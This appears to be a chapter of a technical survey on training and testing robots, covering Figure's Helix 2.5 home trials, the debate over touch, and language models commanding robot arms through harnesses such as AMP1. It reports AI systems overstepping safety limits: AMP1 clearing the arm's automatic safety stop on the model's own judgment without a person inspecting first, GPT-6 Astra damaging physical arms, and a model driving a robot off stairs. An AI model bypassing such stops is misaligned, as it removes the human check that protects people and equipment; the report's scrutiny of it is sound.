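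Simulated training data is cheaper to produce than data from real robots. NVIDIA generated 780,000 simulated movements in 11 hours for GR00T N1, its humanoid model of March 2025, and reported that adding them to real data improved performance by 40%. But simulators only approximate friction, cloth and soft materials, so a grasp that works in simulation may slip on a real towel.

The largest new source of training data is video of people. Figure's *Introducing Index* says the company first tried to buy such video but found the quantity, variety and quality too low, so it built its own collection system, Index. People record everyday activities with a phone app or wearable cameras. According to Леви's *Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении*, Figure counts over 86,000 active contributors a week and receives about 35 minutes of new video every second. That is around 50,000 hours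 a day, or four hours a week per contributor. In 14 minutes, Index collects as many hours of video as there were hours of robot data used to train the first Helix.

Footage of people is less useful per hour, because people and robots look different and move differently. Physical Intelligence calls this a domain gap and notes that earlier projects tried to close it by masking parts of the image or replacing human hands with generated robot hands. Its paper *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) tested whether a large enough policy could do without these techniques. The company fine-tuned π0.5 on an even mix of robot demonstrations of a familiar task and human video that introduced something new. For example, the robot data showed spice racks in many rented homes, and the human video showed one in an apartment new to the robot. A few hours of video raised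 the success rate on the spice rack from 32% to 71%. The same video did not help a model that had not already trained on a wide range of robot data.

In NVIDIA's EgoScale project, prediction error fell almost exactly linearly with the logarithm of the amount of human data, and the scores of physical robots rose too. Each doubling of the data therefore reduced the error by about the same amount, so each further improvement of that size requires twice as much data as the one before.

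### Helix 2.5 in 30 unfamiliar homes

On 17 September 2026, Figure published the largest test so far of whether such training carries over to new places. It rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area, none of which had supplied training data, and sent in humanoids running Helix 2.5. The robots had to make a bed, fold four towels and clear up toys. To measure the effect of Index, Figure also tested a policy with the same architecture and task data but without the human video. PyTorchKR's *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* (2026) reproduces the results:

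| Task | Needed for success | Without Index | With Index |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Make the bed | Two pillows and both duvet corners at the top, duvet smooth | 16 of 140 (11%) | 94 of 140 (67%) |
| Fold towels | All four folded and in the basket | 12 of 140 (9%) | 87 of 140 (62%) |
| Clear up toys | All 13 to 15 in the basket | 7 of 140 (5%) | 56 of 140 (40%) |
| All tasks | | 35 of 420 (8%) | 237 of 420 (56%) |

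Figure's headline comparison is 56% against 9%, although 35 of 420 is 8.3%. The 95% interval for the 56% would be about 52 to 61% if the trials were independent, but the true uncertainty is larger because trials in the same home share a floor, a bed and a layout.

The rules were strict. There was no partial credit, and a trial failed if a person had to step in for safety. Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026) adds that Figure fixed the scoring rules beforehand, with a limit of one minute per toy and three minutes per towel. This makes the robot look worse than it is at single movements. If each toy had the same chance of ending up in the basket, independently of the others, a 40% chance of clearing 14 toys would mean about 94% for each toy:

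0.40^(1/14) ≈ 0.94

The robots could also correct some mistakes. Infobae mentions one walking around the bed to fix a badly placed fold.

"Zero-shot" here means that the homes and objects were new to the model, but the chores weren't. Figure had collected demonstrations of all three chores in other places and fine-tuned a separate copy of the model for each one, so the result doesn't show that the robot could do a fourth chore if asked.

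The comparison also somewhat overstates the benefit of Index. The policy without Index started from random parameters, whereas most VLAs, including Helix 02, start from a model that has already learned from images and text. The difference would probably be smaller against a policy of that kind. Figure separately compared Helix 2.5 with Helix 02, which had trained on data from the place where Figure tested it. Helix 2.5 matched Helix 02's success rate with half as much task data, in homes it had never trained in.

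Figure ran the test itself. It calls the evaluation blind, but Infobae's detailed account of the rules doesn't name the scorers. Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* notes that the results are company figures without independent peer review. Some others in the industry say the robot cannot generalise at all, according to the headline of 极客公园's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026). That is hard to reconcile with 237 successes in homes that supplied no data, unless the homes or objects were much closer to the training data than Figure says. Figure did have an AI model, and then people, check that the test objects did not appear in the task demonstrations. It has also released about four hours of video, according to 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026). In one clip, the robot took more than five minutes to fold four towels.

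Figure also reports a scaling law. It trained four models on increasing amounts of Index, the largest eight times the smallest, and used the smaller runs to predict the error of the largest. The prediction missed by 0.54% of the total variation. But the models' error measures how well they predict recorded actions, and Figure has not shown that it can forecast success in homes as precisely.

RoboDojo's results on generalisation are less favourable. None of the nine highest-ranked policies completed more than 4.25% of the trials in its open-ended category, though three completed over 20% of its long tasks. Learning a chore and repeating it in a new room seems much easier for these policies than working out an unfamiliar task.

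Even so, the Helix 2.5 result weakens the restriction that a robot needs data from the place where it will work. Helix 02 relied on such data, so someone had to prepare each site. If a policy needs no such preparation, whoever commands the robot could use it in a building whose owner never agreed to data collection.

### Whether dexterity needs touch

All three household chores involve large, soft or sturdy objects. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), the roboticist Rodney Brooks argues that robots that learn mainly from video will remain unable to do finer work, because video doesn't record touch. Brooks helped create the Roomba vacuum cleaner, and his current company sells wheeled warehouse robots, which compete with humanoids for investment.

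He begins by arguing that machine learning succeeded with speech, images and text because engineers had found a good way to capture each signal before any learning began. Speech systems split sound into frequency bands, using methods telephone engineers had developed to keep speech intelligible. Image networks used a structure modelled on animals' visual systems, and language models work with word fragments. Nobody has a comparable technology for recording, storing and replaying touch.

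Brooks then argues that human dexterity depends on touch. A hand has about 17,000 pressure receptors in its hairless skin, around 1,000 of them at each fingertip. In an experiment from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden, a woman took seven seconds to pick a match out of a box and light it. With her fingertips anaesthetised, she dropped and fumbled matches and took four times as long. A video of her hands would record the movements in both attempts, but not the sensations that made the first one easy. Similarly, people who teleoperate robots usually feel little or nothing of what the robot touches.

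He also doubts that robots should learn a policy, because people often seem to follow a plan and adjust it by touch instead of choosing each action from what they sense at that moment. He thinks the first profitable use of humanoid robots with even minimal dexterity is more than ten years away.

The comparison with speech and images is the weaker part of this argument. Many current image encoders are transformers without the built-in structure that Brooks describes, and they learn much of what that structure provided in older networks. But engineers still have to supply the images, and learning cannot recover a signal that the sensors never recorded. The match experiment is better evidence. It shows that touch makes the task faster and more reliable, but not that the task is impossible without it, because the woman did light the match and could still feel forces in the rest of her hand.

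Results since then have not refuted Brooks. Helix 2.5 learned mainly from video, but Benjie Holson, a colleague Brooks quotes, had already listed folding towels among the jobs that need no finger sensing and tolerate errors of 1 to 3 cm. EgoScale challenges Brooks's view more, because adding human video improved a robot's scores on manipulation with a dexterous hand. However, NVIDIA also trained on robot data, and its tasks included folding a shirt, which Holson groups with towels as easy.

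Figure's engineers have added touch to Helix 02, which uses fingertip sensors and cameras in the palms. Figure says these let the robot pick out single pills. That supports Brooks's view that touch is valuable, but it counts against his timetable if the skill is reliable. Figure's demonstrations don't show whether it is. When the company showed Helix 02 emptying and refilling a dishwasher, The Decoder's *figure ai shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty* noted that Figure gave no error rates or number of attempts. A more direct test of the value of touch would be to train two policies, identical except that only one gets touch readings, and have both pick matches out of a box.

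## General-purpose models that command a robot arm directly

A general-purpose model that commands a robot arm directly needs the arm, some cameras and a description of how to operate them. It doesn't need recordings of the job or a trained policy that someone could withhold. In the Embody tests of July 2026, the best model completed 5.5% of its kitchen trials. By November, research groups had reported success rates from 22% to 96%, on different tasks and with different models and harnesses.

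### The loop and two ways to act in it

All of these groups ran some version of the loop from the cube example:

1. Give the model the task and the instructions for operating the robot.
2. Send it the latest pictures and readings, or wait for it to ask for them.
3. Receive the model's next call.
4. If the call asks for an impossible movement, return an error and go back to step 3.
5. Otherwise, carry out the call and measure where the arm ended up.
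6. Add the result to the record and go back to step 2, unless the model has ended the attempt, a success check has passed, or the time or movement allowance has run out.

The groups differed in what a call can contain. In the harness that Zhang and colleagues used, a call names a target for one or both grippers. Jia, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Agent as Policy for Robotic Manipulation*, and Bagherieh, Appiah Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *On Agentic Manipulation Policies*, let the model write and run code during the task. This code can measure where an object is, work out a grasp and send a series of movements, so one call can replace many. The programs in *Code as Policies* could do this too, but the model wrote each one before the robot moved, and the program needed a rule for everything that might go wrong. When the model writes code during the task, it sees what each program did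 before it writes the next one.

Jia and colleagues write step 3 as

u_k ~ π_θ(· | g, I, H_k, W_k)

where u_k is the model's k-th call, g is the task, I is the documentation for the robot, H_k is the record so far and W_k is the set of files the model has saved. The symbol ~ means that the model draws its call from a probability distribution, so two attempts from the same starting position can differ. The model's parameters, θ, don't change. Whatever it learns during a task has to be in the record or the files.

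One program that a model wrote in their tests located objects from two pictures. A pixel fixes only the direction from the camera to the object, so each picture gives a line in space. Because of small errors the two lines rarely cross, and the program looks for the distances *a* and *b* along them that minimise

‖(t₁ + a d₁) − (t₂ + b d₂)‖

where t₁ and t₂ are the camera positions and d₁ and d₂ the directions. Suppose, with invented numbers in metres, that an overhead camera sees the object straight below it, at 0.40 forward and 0.10 left. A wrist camera at (0.10, 0.104, 0.33) sees it forward and down at 45 degrees. The lines come closest at (0.40, 0.100, 0.03) and (0.40, 0.104, 0.03). The program returns the midpoint, and the gap of 4 mm shows that the pictures roughly agree. A gap of several centimetres would suggest that the model had picked pixels on two different objects.

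### GPT-6 Astra on RoboDojo

RoboDojo has 42 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot. Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra 50 attempts at each, 2,100 in all, with three colour cameras and no depth readings. An attempt ended after 100 calls, or sooner if the arms used up the benchmark's allowance of movement. The overall score is the average of five category scores:

| Category | GPT-6 Astra | DM0.5, the best trained policy |
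| --- | --- | --- |
| Generalisation (12 tasks) | 30.50% | 10.95% |
| Open-ended (8) | 31.00% | 2.08% |
| Memory (6) | 38.67% | 47.44% |
| Long tasks (8) | 8.25% | 19.50% |
| Precision (8) | 4.00% | 16.75% |
| Average | 22.48% | 19.34% |

With the same harness, GPT-5.5 averaged 0.88%. DeepSeek-Flash, which had only ten attempts per task, averaged 1.92%. The result therefore applies to one model and is weak evidence about language models in general.

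GPT-6 Astra did best on tasks where the main difficulty was working out what to do. It arranged objects into the largest possible number in 60% of attempts, compared with 4.7% for the best trained policy on that task. It also solved an equation in 40% of attempts, a task at which no trained policy ever succeeded. It did worst when the movement itself was the hard part. It built a tower in 2% of attempts, compared with 78.7% for the best trained policy, and never managed to insert tubes into a rack, which the best trained policy did in 59.3%. In a mahjong task, Zhang and colleagues saw it pick out the right tile, but it failed all 50 attempts, while one trained policy succeeded in 90%. Some failures came from lifting too little, approaching at a bad angle or correcting too late. In one attempt, it knocked the tower over while reaching for the next block.

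The harness may explain part of this weakness. A single target can't express a continuous push, and the model had to judge distances from flat pictures. In a separate test, GPT-6 Astra wrote a program that played a piano with two simulated hands by setting 45 joint values every 0.05 seconds. After 33 attempts, the model scored 0.90 out of 1 on a two-handed version of "Twinkle, Twinkle, Little Star", slightly above the 0.89 of a network trained by reinforcement learning. So the model could produce fast, coordinated movement when it could write code and practise. But it reached only 0.60 on an excerpt from a Chopin nocturne, and the "Twinkle" program fell below 0.70 when the researchers shifted the tune by two or three semitones.

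The comparison with the trained policies was also a little uneven, because the language models received a written description of each task and its scoring stages and the policies did not.

GPT-6 Astra did worse when given a demonstration. Across 340 matched combinations of task and layout, it succeeded in 22.9% without a demonstration, 17.9% with pictures and gripper positions from a successful attempt in another layout, and 12.9% with a written description of the same attempt. The model may have copied positions that were wrong for the new layout, but Zhang and colleagues did not test that explanation.

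It was better at correcting its own movements. The researchers retested it on eight layouts of a pick-up task that it had already solved. It still solved all eight when they turned every picture upside down, and it solved three when they added a random error averaging 10 cm to every commanded movement. It could hardly have solved those three without the feedback in step 6 of the loop.

Zhang and colleagues halted their tests on physical arms because of damage that this feedback did not prevent, though nobody was injured. They kept records of 33 attempts at 12 tasks, of which one, at stacking bowls, fully succeeded. One in 33 is not a fair estimate of the setup's success rate, because they stopped early and kept records of only a selection of attempts. The damage is reason enough not to run the setup unattended.

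### Assembly, dice and towels on a real arm

In the same month, Jia and colleagues reported much better results on real arms with the same model. They ran GPT-6 Astra inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and connected it to a six-joint arm, an overhead camera and a wrist camera that also measures depth. Each attempt could last up to two hours, and people judged whether it had succeeded.

| Task | Successes |
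| --- | --- |
| Assemble eight parts into four pairs | 8 of 10 |
| Build a six-cube pyramid | 10 of 10 |
| Build two towers | 10 of 10 |
| Build a six-cube tower | 9 of 10 |
| Turn six dice to a given number | 10 of 10 |
| Throw an object at a target | 9 of 10 |
| Fold a towel with two arms, one end after the other | 5 of 5 |
| Fold a towel with two arms, both ends together | 3 of 5 |

The success rate was at least 80% in seven of the eight configurations, and 64 of 70 attempts succeeded overall. But the samples are small, and by the formula in the discussion of walking controllers, ten successes out of ten are still compatible with a failure rate of 26%. Jia and colleagues call the results zero-shot, and the arm had not practised. However, the assembly and towel tasks came with a video of a person doing the job, and the assembly video also had a written guide with timestamps, so the model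 did not have to work out the procedure from nothing.

The assembly result is surprising because GPT-6 Astra failed every time at inserting tubes in RoboDojo. The real parts had about 0.7 to 2.8 mm of clearance on each side. The model could measure, try and measure again, so it did not have to be that accurate on the first try. In one run, a tube fell over whenever the gripper released it. The model tried a grasp tilted by 15 degrees, lowered the tube upright and backed the gripper away to see whether the tube stayed standing. It then enlarged a camera image to check the pin's alignment and lowered the pin a little at a time, checking new images as it went. The run took 48.6 minutes, and the robot was moving for less than a quarter of that time.

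Jia and colleagues tested whether it matters that the model can change its code during the task by comparing their system with Graph as Policy and ASPIRE, in which a language model prepares the program beforehand. All three used GPT-6 Astra. ASPIRE's programs succeeded in 25 of 25 simulated attempts at the pyramid, and ASPIRE then refined its code on the physical arm. With the finished program fixed, it built the pyramid in one of ten real attempts. It assembled two pairs of parts in two of five attempts and four pairs in none of ten. Graph as Policy failed every real attempt. The researchers adapted both rival systems to their own arm, and the systems' developers might have got better results. Still, ASPIRE built one pyramid and Jia and colleagues' system built ten, which is a large difference.

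Other models could also do this. On the two-pair assembly, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 also succeeded in all five attempts, and Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded in three. Of the weaker models, GPT-5.6 Terra succeeded in one and GPT-5.6 Luna in none. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run, packed four objects into a box in five of five real attempts.

A smaller open-weight model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, solved only 0.8% of the tasks on a simulated benchmark called VLA-Arena. After Jia and colleagues trained it on 5,658 successful attempts by GPT-6 Astra at other tasks, it solved 57.5%. If someone misuses a robot, a company can refuse to serve them its model, but it cannot take back a model they have already downloaded.

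### Apple's AMP1, from instruction to banana in bowl

Bagherieh and colleagues at Apple built a harness called AMP1 and ran it with 13 models. Its software groups the cameras' depth measurements into objects and lists each one with its position, size and colour. The model can correct errors in this list. The model sends the arm a series of gripper positions, each with an arrival time, and the harness rejects any series that would take the arm beyond its reach or move it too fast. The harness has no function for choosing a grasp, and it checks for collisions only if the model requests it.

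For example, in one simulated attempt, Claude Opus 5.5 was told to pick up the banana and place it in the bowl. The attempt took eight turns. In the first, the model's code read the instruction, listed the objects and displayed two camera views. In the second, it fetched the points that belonged to the banana, fitted a box around them and read the height of the table.

In the third turn, the model planned the grasp. The middle of a curved object can lie outside the object, so the model chose the point on the banana nearest to the middle and planned to close the fingers across the banana's width. It previewed the movement and ran a collision check, which showed that the gripper would touch both the banana and the table. In the fourth turn, the model accepted contact with the banana, which a grasp requires, and raised the gripper's planned position to avoid the table before moving the arm.

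In turn five, the wrist camera showed the banana between the open fingers, and the model closed them and lifted. The gripper reading rose from 0.28 to 0.55, on a scale where 1 is fully closed. In turn six, the model inferred that the banana had slipped or turned, and it looked for the bowl again instead of reusing its position from turn one. In turn seven, it estimated that the banana hung about 7 cm below the gripper, carried it high enough to clear the rim and lowered it. In turn eight, it opened the gripper, and the simulator's check confirmed that the banana was in the bowl.

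This task comes from RoboLab-120, a benchmark of 120 simulated tasks. With ten attempts at each task, AMP1 succeeded 85.6% of the time with Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 82.8% with Opus 5.5. Bagherieh and colleagues attribute about two-thirds of the failures to faults in the benchmark. The best VLA on the public leaderboard succeeded 49.2% of the time, and the best WAM, FLUX 3 Action, 42.9%. When the instructions were vaguer and left out the names of objects, FLUX 3 Action's success rate fell to 28.4%, while AMP1's rate with Gemini 4 Argon fell by less than two percentage points.

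AMP1 sometimes found unusual solutions. In one task, it had to put a bowl on a plate, but the bowl was upside down on top of a bin and too wide to grip. It slid the plate against the bin and pushed the bowl off the edge onto the plate. Another time, it used a wooden spoon to tip over a mustard bottle that was 4 cm out of reach. Such solutions were not typical. In 1,200 simulated attempts with Opus 5.5, the model pushed an object it could not grasp in 4% of attempts, while it measured a container before putting something into it in 66%.

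### Real trials and the recovery function

For the physical tests, Bagherieh and colleagues used 12 tasks and three identical Franka robot arms. The tasks included packing cans, nesting cups, and covering cubes with cups and then uncovering the yellow one. Each system made nine attempts per task with up to five minutes of movement, not counting the time the model spent reasoning.

AMP1 with Opus 5.5 succeeded in 104 of 108 trials, FLUX 3 Action in 49 and π0.5 in 30. The trained policies often picked up the wrong object, including a hammer they were instructed to leave, or kept trying a grasp that could not work. AMP1 failed twice because it spilled cubes while pouring them and twice because a bowl rolled off the table.

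However, the systems did not run under the same rules. The Franka arm stops when its controller estimates that an outside force has passed a set threshold, which usually means the arm has hit something. It cannot move again until someone or something clears the error. AMP1 had one function to read the state of the arm and another to request recovery. The trained policies had neither, so any such stop ended their trial and counted as a failure.

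Bagherieh and colleagues also ran AMP1 without the two functions, and it succeeded in 94 of 108 trials. Most of the loss came from packing cans into a bin, where it fell from nine successes to three. The paper's main claim is that AMP1 failed 15 times less often than FLUX 3 Action and 20 times less often than π0.5, which comes from

59 / 4 ≈ 15 and 78 / 4 ≈ 20

With the same rule for everyone, AMP1 has 14 failures instead of four:

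59 / 14 ≈ 4 and 78 / 14 ≈ 6

AMP1 is still far ahead, but by much less than the main claim suggests. It is unknown how many of their failed trials the trained policies would have completed with a recovery function.

The automatic stop also protects people and equipment. A person who has to clear it can first look at what the arm has hit. AMP1 could clear the stop on the model's own judgment and continue. The recovery function made the robot more useful partly because the robot no longer had to wait for a person to clear the stop.

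### Without depth or calibration

Most cheap cameras don't measure depth, and a robot that someone has just taken over may come without calibration data, the numbers that convert a pixel into a direction from the arm's base. Bagherieh and colleagues tested how much these matter by taking them away one after another on RoboLab-120:

| What Opus 5.5 received | Success | Model calls per attempt |
| --- | --- | --- |
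| Pictures, calibration, depth and the object list | 82.8% | 34.8 |
| No object list | 81.9% | 38.7 |
| No object list or depth | 81.1% | 46.3 |
| Pictures only | 75.8% | 53.5 |

The model rebuilt most of the missing information by measuring. Without depth, it used two views, as in the triangulation example. Without calibration, it first had to work out its own camera. In one attempt at packing cans, it moved the gripper to several known positions, took a picture at each and matched small details between the pictures. Its program then looked for the values that minimise

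Σ ‖x_ij − proj(P_j; K, C, G_i)‖²

- x_ij is the pixel where detail j appears in picture i.
- P_j is the unknown position of that detail in the room.
- K describes the lens, and C is the camera's fixed position and angle on the gripper. Both are unknown.
- G_i is the gripper's pose for picture i, which the arm's joint readings supply.
- proj calculates where the detail should appear in the picture, given all of these.

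The first calibration placed the camera 2.8 metres up the gripper's axis. Until then, the gripper had only shifted and turned about that axis. With such movements, raising the camera and the scene by the same amount would leave the pictures unchanged, so the data could not rule out this position. The model identified the problem, added two pictures with the gripper tilted and got a usable result. The calibration and the measurements that followed took 16 of the attempt's 44 calls, all before the first grasp.

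Weaker models could not do this. With pictures only, Claude Haiku 5.5 dropped from 51.6% to 10.7%. Replacing the pictures with written descriptions lowered even Opus 5.5's score to 36.8%. A description leaves out details such as whether the gripper lines up with the object.

Ready-made skills had the opposite pattern. When Bagherieh and colleagues added routines for picking and placing, the six weakest models improved, the weakest by 17.6 points, while the four strongest got worse by up to 7.5 points. When a routine retries a grasp internally, the model receives only the result, success or failure, and a strong model does better if it can see what went wrong.

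In these results, withholding depth data, calibration or ready-made skills holds back a weak model much more than a strong one. Withholding them is therefore less useful for limiting what a strong model can do with an arm.

### Practice and a folder of notes

AMP1 normally starts every attempt with no memory of earlier ones. In a further experiment on RoboDojo, Bagherieh and colleagues let Opus 5.5 practise and gave it a folder that it could read at the start of each attempt. In each round, four instances of the model attempted a task, each in a different layout, and learned only whether each attempt had succeeded. One of the instances then read the records of all the attempts and rewrote the folder. Practice stopped after 12 rounds, or earlier if the model judged that it could do the task reliably. The model's parameters did not change.

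On new layouts, the success rate rose from 26.4% without practice to 84.1% with it. The best entry on the RoboDojo leaderboard at the time scored 68.9%. A single run of practice would probably score lower than 84.1%, because the researchers repeated the practice five times for each task and used the run that did best on a separate set of layouts. The full procedure could take 240 practice attempts per task.

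The mahjong task that GPT-6 Astra always failed is an example of how the folder helps. The robot has to stand a tile at the end of a row. The tile must be the right way up to count as a success, but the instruction leaves this out. After one success and one failure in the same round, the model enlarged the last picture from each and found that the red symbol was at the bottom in one and at the top in the other. It traced the difference to which end of the tile the gripper had picked up, and wrote down which end was the top. One round later it added a rule about when to open the gripper, and success on new layouts went from 10% to 100%.

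A rule like this still works in a new layout, unlike a recorded path, which may be why the folder helped and single demonstrations hurt. Some of the notes also helped with other tasks. In another test, the model tried each of the 42 tasks once, in random order, and kept only general lessons. Its overall success rate rose to 57.6%, though this was a single run with one task order.

The folder usually holds notes and a library of code, so people can read it, which they can't usefully do with the parameters of a trained policy. They can also copy it to other models, so once one model has learned to operate a certain robot, weaker models can gain part of that skill. Haiku 5.5 reached 19.8% with notes from its own practice and 42.7% with notes from Opus 5.5.

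Practice requires a way to check whether each attempt succeeded and a way to put the objects back afterward. Both are easier to provide in a simulator than in a real building.

### A harder exam

*Embodied First Exam* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such help matters. The exam has 1,156 simulated tasks on 47 robots, from single arms to humanoids and aerial robots. An agent may command the robot directly, write a program for it or train a policy. The researchers tested eight agents on a core set of 456 hard tasks, with one attempt per test.

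In the Standard setting, an agent receives only what the robot's sensors measure and usually cannot start again, although the simulator waits while the agent thinks. GPT-6 Astra solved 33.6% of these tests, Opus 5.5 solved 25.0%, Gemini 4 Argon solved 24.1%, and the next best agent, Kimi 3.1 Pro, solved 10.1%. These rates are low partly because Wang and colleagues left out tasks that they judged easy or that a smaller model, GPT-6 Luna, had solved. Leaving out the tasks GPT-6 Luna solved may have put GPT-6 Astra at a disadvantage, because the two models belong to the same family and probably are good at the same tasks.

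In the Privileged setting, an agent can read the exact state of the simulator and restart any number of times. On the 391 tasks with both versions, GPT-6 Astra solved 77% of the Privileged tests and 30% of the Standard ones. Restarts helped it more than knowing exactly where everything was. So much of what these models can do with a robot depends on being able to fail and start over, which a model often could not rely on in a real building.

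The agents also did worse under time pressure. On 54 tasks, mostly ones where timing is essential, Wang and colleagues kept the simulation running while the agent was thinking. GPT-6 Astra then solved 17 tasks instead of 23, Gemini 4 Argon five instead of 15, and Opus 5.5 four instead of ten. In a soccer task, some agents that had a graphics processor and a training library trained a policy, and only trained policies won.

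The researchers also had language models label where each failed attempt went wrong. The failure usually came in the first stage of the task, such as opening the fridge before putting a tomato inside. Weaker agents often failed before making the necessary contact with anything.

### Why the scores differ so much

| Test | Model | What it sends | Limit per attempt | Success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
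| RoboDojo, single targets | GPT-6 Astra | Gripper targets | 100 calls and a movement limit | 22.5% |
| RoboDojo, AMP1 without practice | Opus 5.5 | Code | A movement limit | 26.4% |
| Embodied First Exam, Standard | GPT-6 Astra | Its own choice | Varies by task | 33.6% |
| RoboLab-120, AMP1 | Gemini 4 Argon | Code | 20 to 300 seconds of movement | 85.6% |
| Assembly, blocks, dice, throwing and towels, real arms | GPT-6 Astra | Code and direct commands | Two hours | 91% |
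| Apple's 12 tasks, real arm | Opus 5.5 | Code | Five minutes of movement | 96% |

Several factors vary between rows, but a few comparisons hold most of them constant. The effect of the model is clearest when the harness is the same. On RoboLab-120, AMP1's success rate ranged from 12.8% with the weakest of its 13 models to 85.6% with the strongest.

The harness can matter almost as much. Researchers at NVIDIA reported that Opus 5.5 scored 25.3% on 30 of the RoboLab tasks with a harness called Astranomy. With AMP1, the same model scored 84.7% on the same tasks. According to Bagherieh and colleagues, a model using Astranomy chooses one small movement at a time, cannot run code and has no list of objects that it can edit. A developer who had tested Opus 5.5 only with Astranomy would have badly underestimated it. But a harness that works poorly with one model can work decently with another. GPT-6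 Astra scored 74.8% on the full benchmark with Astranomy.

AMP1's scores on the two simulated benchmarks differ mostly because RoboDojo's tasks are harder than RoboLab-120's. Given only pictures, AMP1 with Opus 5.5 succeeded in 75.8% of attempts on RoboLab-120 and, before practice, in 26.4% on RoboDojo. The model, harness and type of input were the same. RoboLab-120 consists of pick-and-place tasks for one arm, while RoboDojo requires two arms and includes pouring, insertion and targets that move.

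There is less evidence on the effect of limits. In one of the interference tests, Zhang and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra with only a wrist camera, and it used up its allowance of calls or movement before it could pick up a corkscrew. With a larger allowance, it succeeded in 38 calls. The original limit was 100 calls, so the limit on movement had probably stopped it. Jia and colleagues allowed two hours, so an attempt could include many failed grasps and still count as a success.

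None of these comparisons explains why GPT-6 Astra damaged robot arms in one laboratory and folded towels in another. Jia and colleagues gave it depth measurements and let it check them with code it wrote, which may have prevented some collisions, but the two laboratories also used different arms and tasks.

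## Walking robots, drones and humanoids

The robot arms in these tests had fixed bases. The joint readings therefore gave the position of the gripper, and nothing fell over while a language model worked out the next command. A machine that moves around may also have to keep its balance, work out where it is, remember what is out of view and stop before it hits something. Its own software can do much of this:

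| Demand | What the machine's own software can do | What may fall to the language model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Balance | Adjust the motors many times a second | Usually nothing |
| Position | Match laser or camera readings to a map | Estimating the position from pictures and past commands |
| Layout | Build a map of walls and obstacles | Reading the map and remembering which objects are where |
| Collisions | Stop at obstacles it detects, or steer around them | Recognising hazards the sensors miss and choosing a safe speed |

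Robots differ in how much of this software they have, which makes their test results hard to compare.

### Balance, position and reaction time

Language models rarely handle balance. A drone has a flight controller, a program that sends commands directly to the motors and keeps the drone level even when the pilot does nothing. *Robot builds a robot's brain* (2025), which presents a drone control station with AI-generated software, compares the flight controller to the part of the brain that handles breathing. AI was not used to write a flight controller for the project, because it might not have been ready for such a large job.

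Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Meta trained a single network, BFM-Zero, to control a humanoid robot's whole body. According to the CMU Robotics Institute's *CMU, Meta Develop New Framework That Allows Humanoids To Learn Independently*, it moves smoothly between motions and goals, and its developers see it as a starting point for robots that can recover from unexpected events. Some tests of robots do not cover balance. In *HomeLoop* (2026), a simulated household benchmark, a path planner opens doors along the route and finds a new one if a person is in the way. The robots just follow the planned paths, so a high score is no evidence that a robot can stay on its feet.

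Errors in position grow with distance. If a robot walks a distance *d* while its estimate of its heading is off by an angle δ, it ends up to one side of where it should be by

d sin δ

A robot that travels 10 metres with a heading error of 5 degrees ends up 0.87 metres off course, enough to hit the wall beside a doorway. Many robots limit this error with simultaneous localization and mapping (SLAM), which builds a map from sensor readings and locates the robot on it. Without SLAM or a similar program, the language model has to detect the error from the pictures. Berman and colleagues found that keeping track of position was the main bottleneck in navigation, both in simulation and with the robot dog that never completed its office loop.

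Reaction time matters most when the robot has no automatic obstacle avoidance. Without extended reasoning, the models that Berman and colleagues tested took 2.5 to 5 seconds per command. A robot moving at half a metre per second covers 1.25 to 2.5 metres in that time. The model can command short moves with a stop after each one, but then the robot is too slow to follow a person.

### Passing the butter

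In October 2025, *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on a robot whose built-in software did almost all the low-level work. The researchers are at Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents. They used a TurtleBot 4, a wheeled base with a camera and a laser scanner but no arm. Its software handles mapping and localization (SLAM), path planning and obstacle avoidance. The model could drive a set distance, turn, take a photo, look at the map, send the robot to a point on the map and exchange messages with people.

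Six models made five attempts at each of six tasks. Three people also drove the robot remotely with the same tools, and they did not know the tasks or the layout beforehand.

| Task | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Best model on that task | Humans |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Go to the entrance and find the packages | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Work out which package holds the butter | 40% | 80% | 100% |
| Notice that the user has moved, and ask where they are | 0% | 0% | 100% |
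| Wait until the user confirms taking the butter | 20% | 20% | 67% |
| Cross the home in stages of at most 4 metres | 40% | 60% | 100% |
| Do the whole delivery within 15 minutes | 40% | 40% | 100% |
| Average | 40% | | 95% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest average of the models, with 12 successes in 30 attempts. Claude Opus 4.1 had 11, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The gap between the models and the humans is much too large to be due to chance.

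One of the tasks that models failed most often required little skill in moving or seeing. The robot only had to wait in place until someone confirmed taking the butter, and the models managed this in 3 of 30 attempts. In one attempt, Grok 4 announced that the butter had arrived and sent the robot back to its dock six seconds later.

In other failures, the model lost track of the robot's position. In one attempt, Opus 4.1 correctly suspected which package was the right one and turned the robot 45 degrees to the right for a better view. It overshot, turned 90 degrees left, and then another 90 degrees left. The model then wrote that it was lost and gave up. The researchers attributed its 60% score on the task with 4-metre stages to luck, because the models kept choosing points on a straight line to the target, through walls, and after enough failed attempts the robot had sometimes drifted around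 the corner.

The robot's built-in obstacle avoidance did not protect it from stairs. The models drove the robot down stairs until the researchers told them it had wheels. After that, they avoided stairs they recognised, but they often mistook stairs for ramps. Once, a model moved the robot closer to some stairs to take a picture and warn people about them, and drove it over the edge. A laser scanner that sweeps horizontally detects walls but not a missing floor, which may be why the robot's software didn't stop it.

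Gemini ER 1.5, a version of Gemini that Google trained further for robotics, averaged only 27%. Sharrock and colleagues take this as a sign that such training does little for practical intelligence. But they note that Gemini ER 1.5 responds about as fast as the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash. If Google built it on Flash, the comparison with Gemini 2.5 Pro partly reflects the difference in model size.

### Programming a robot dog

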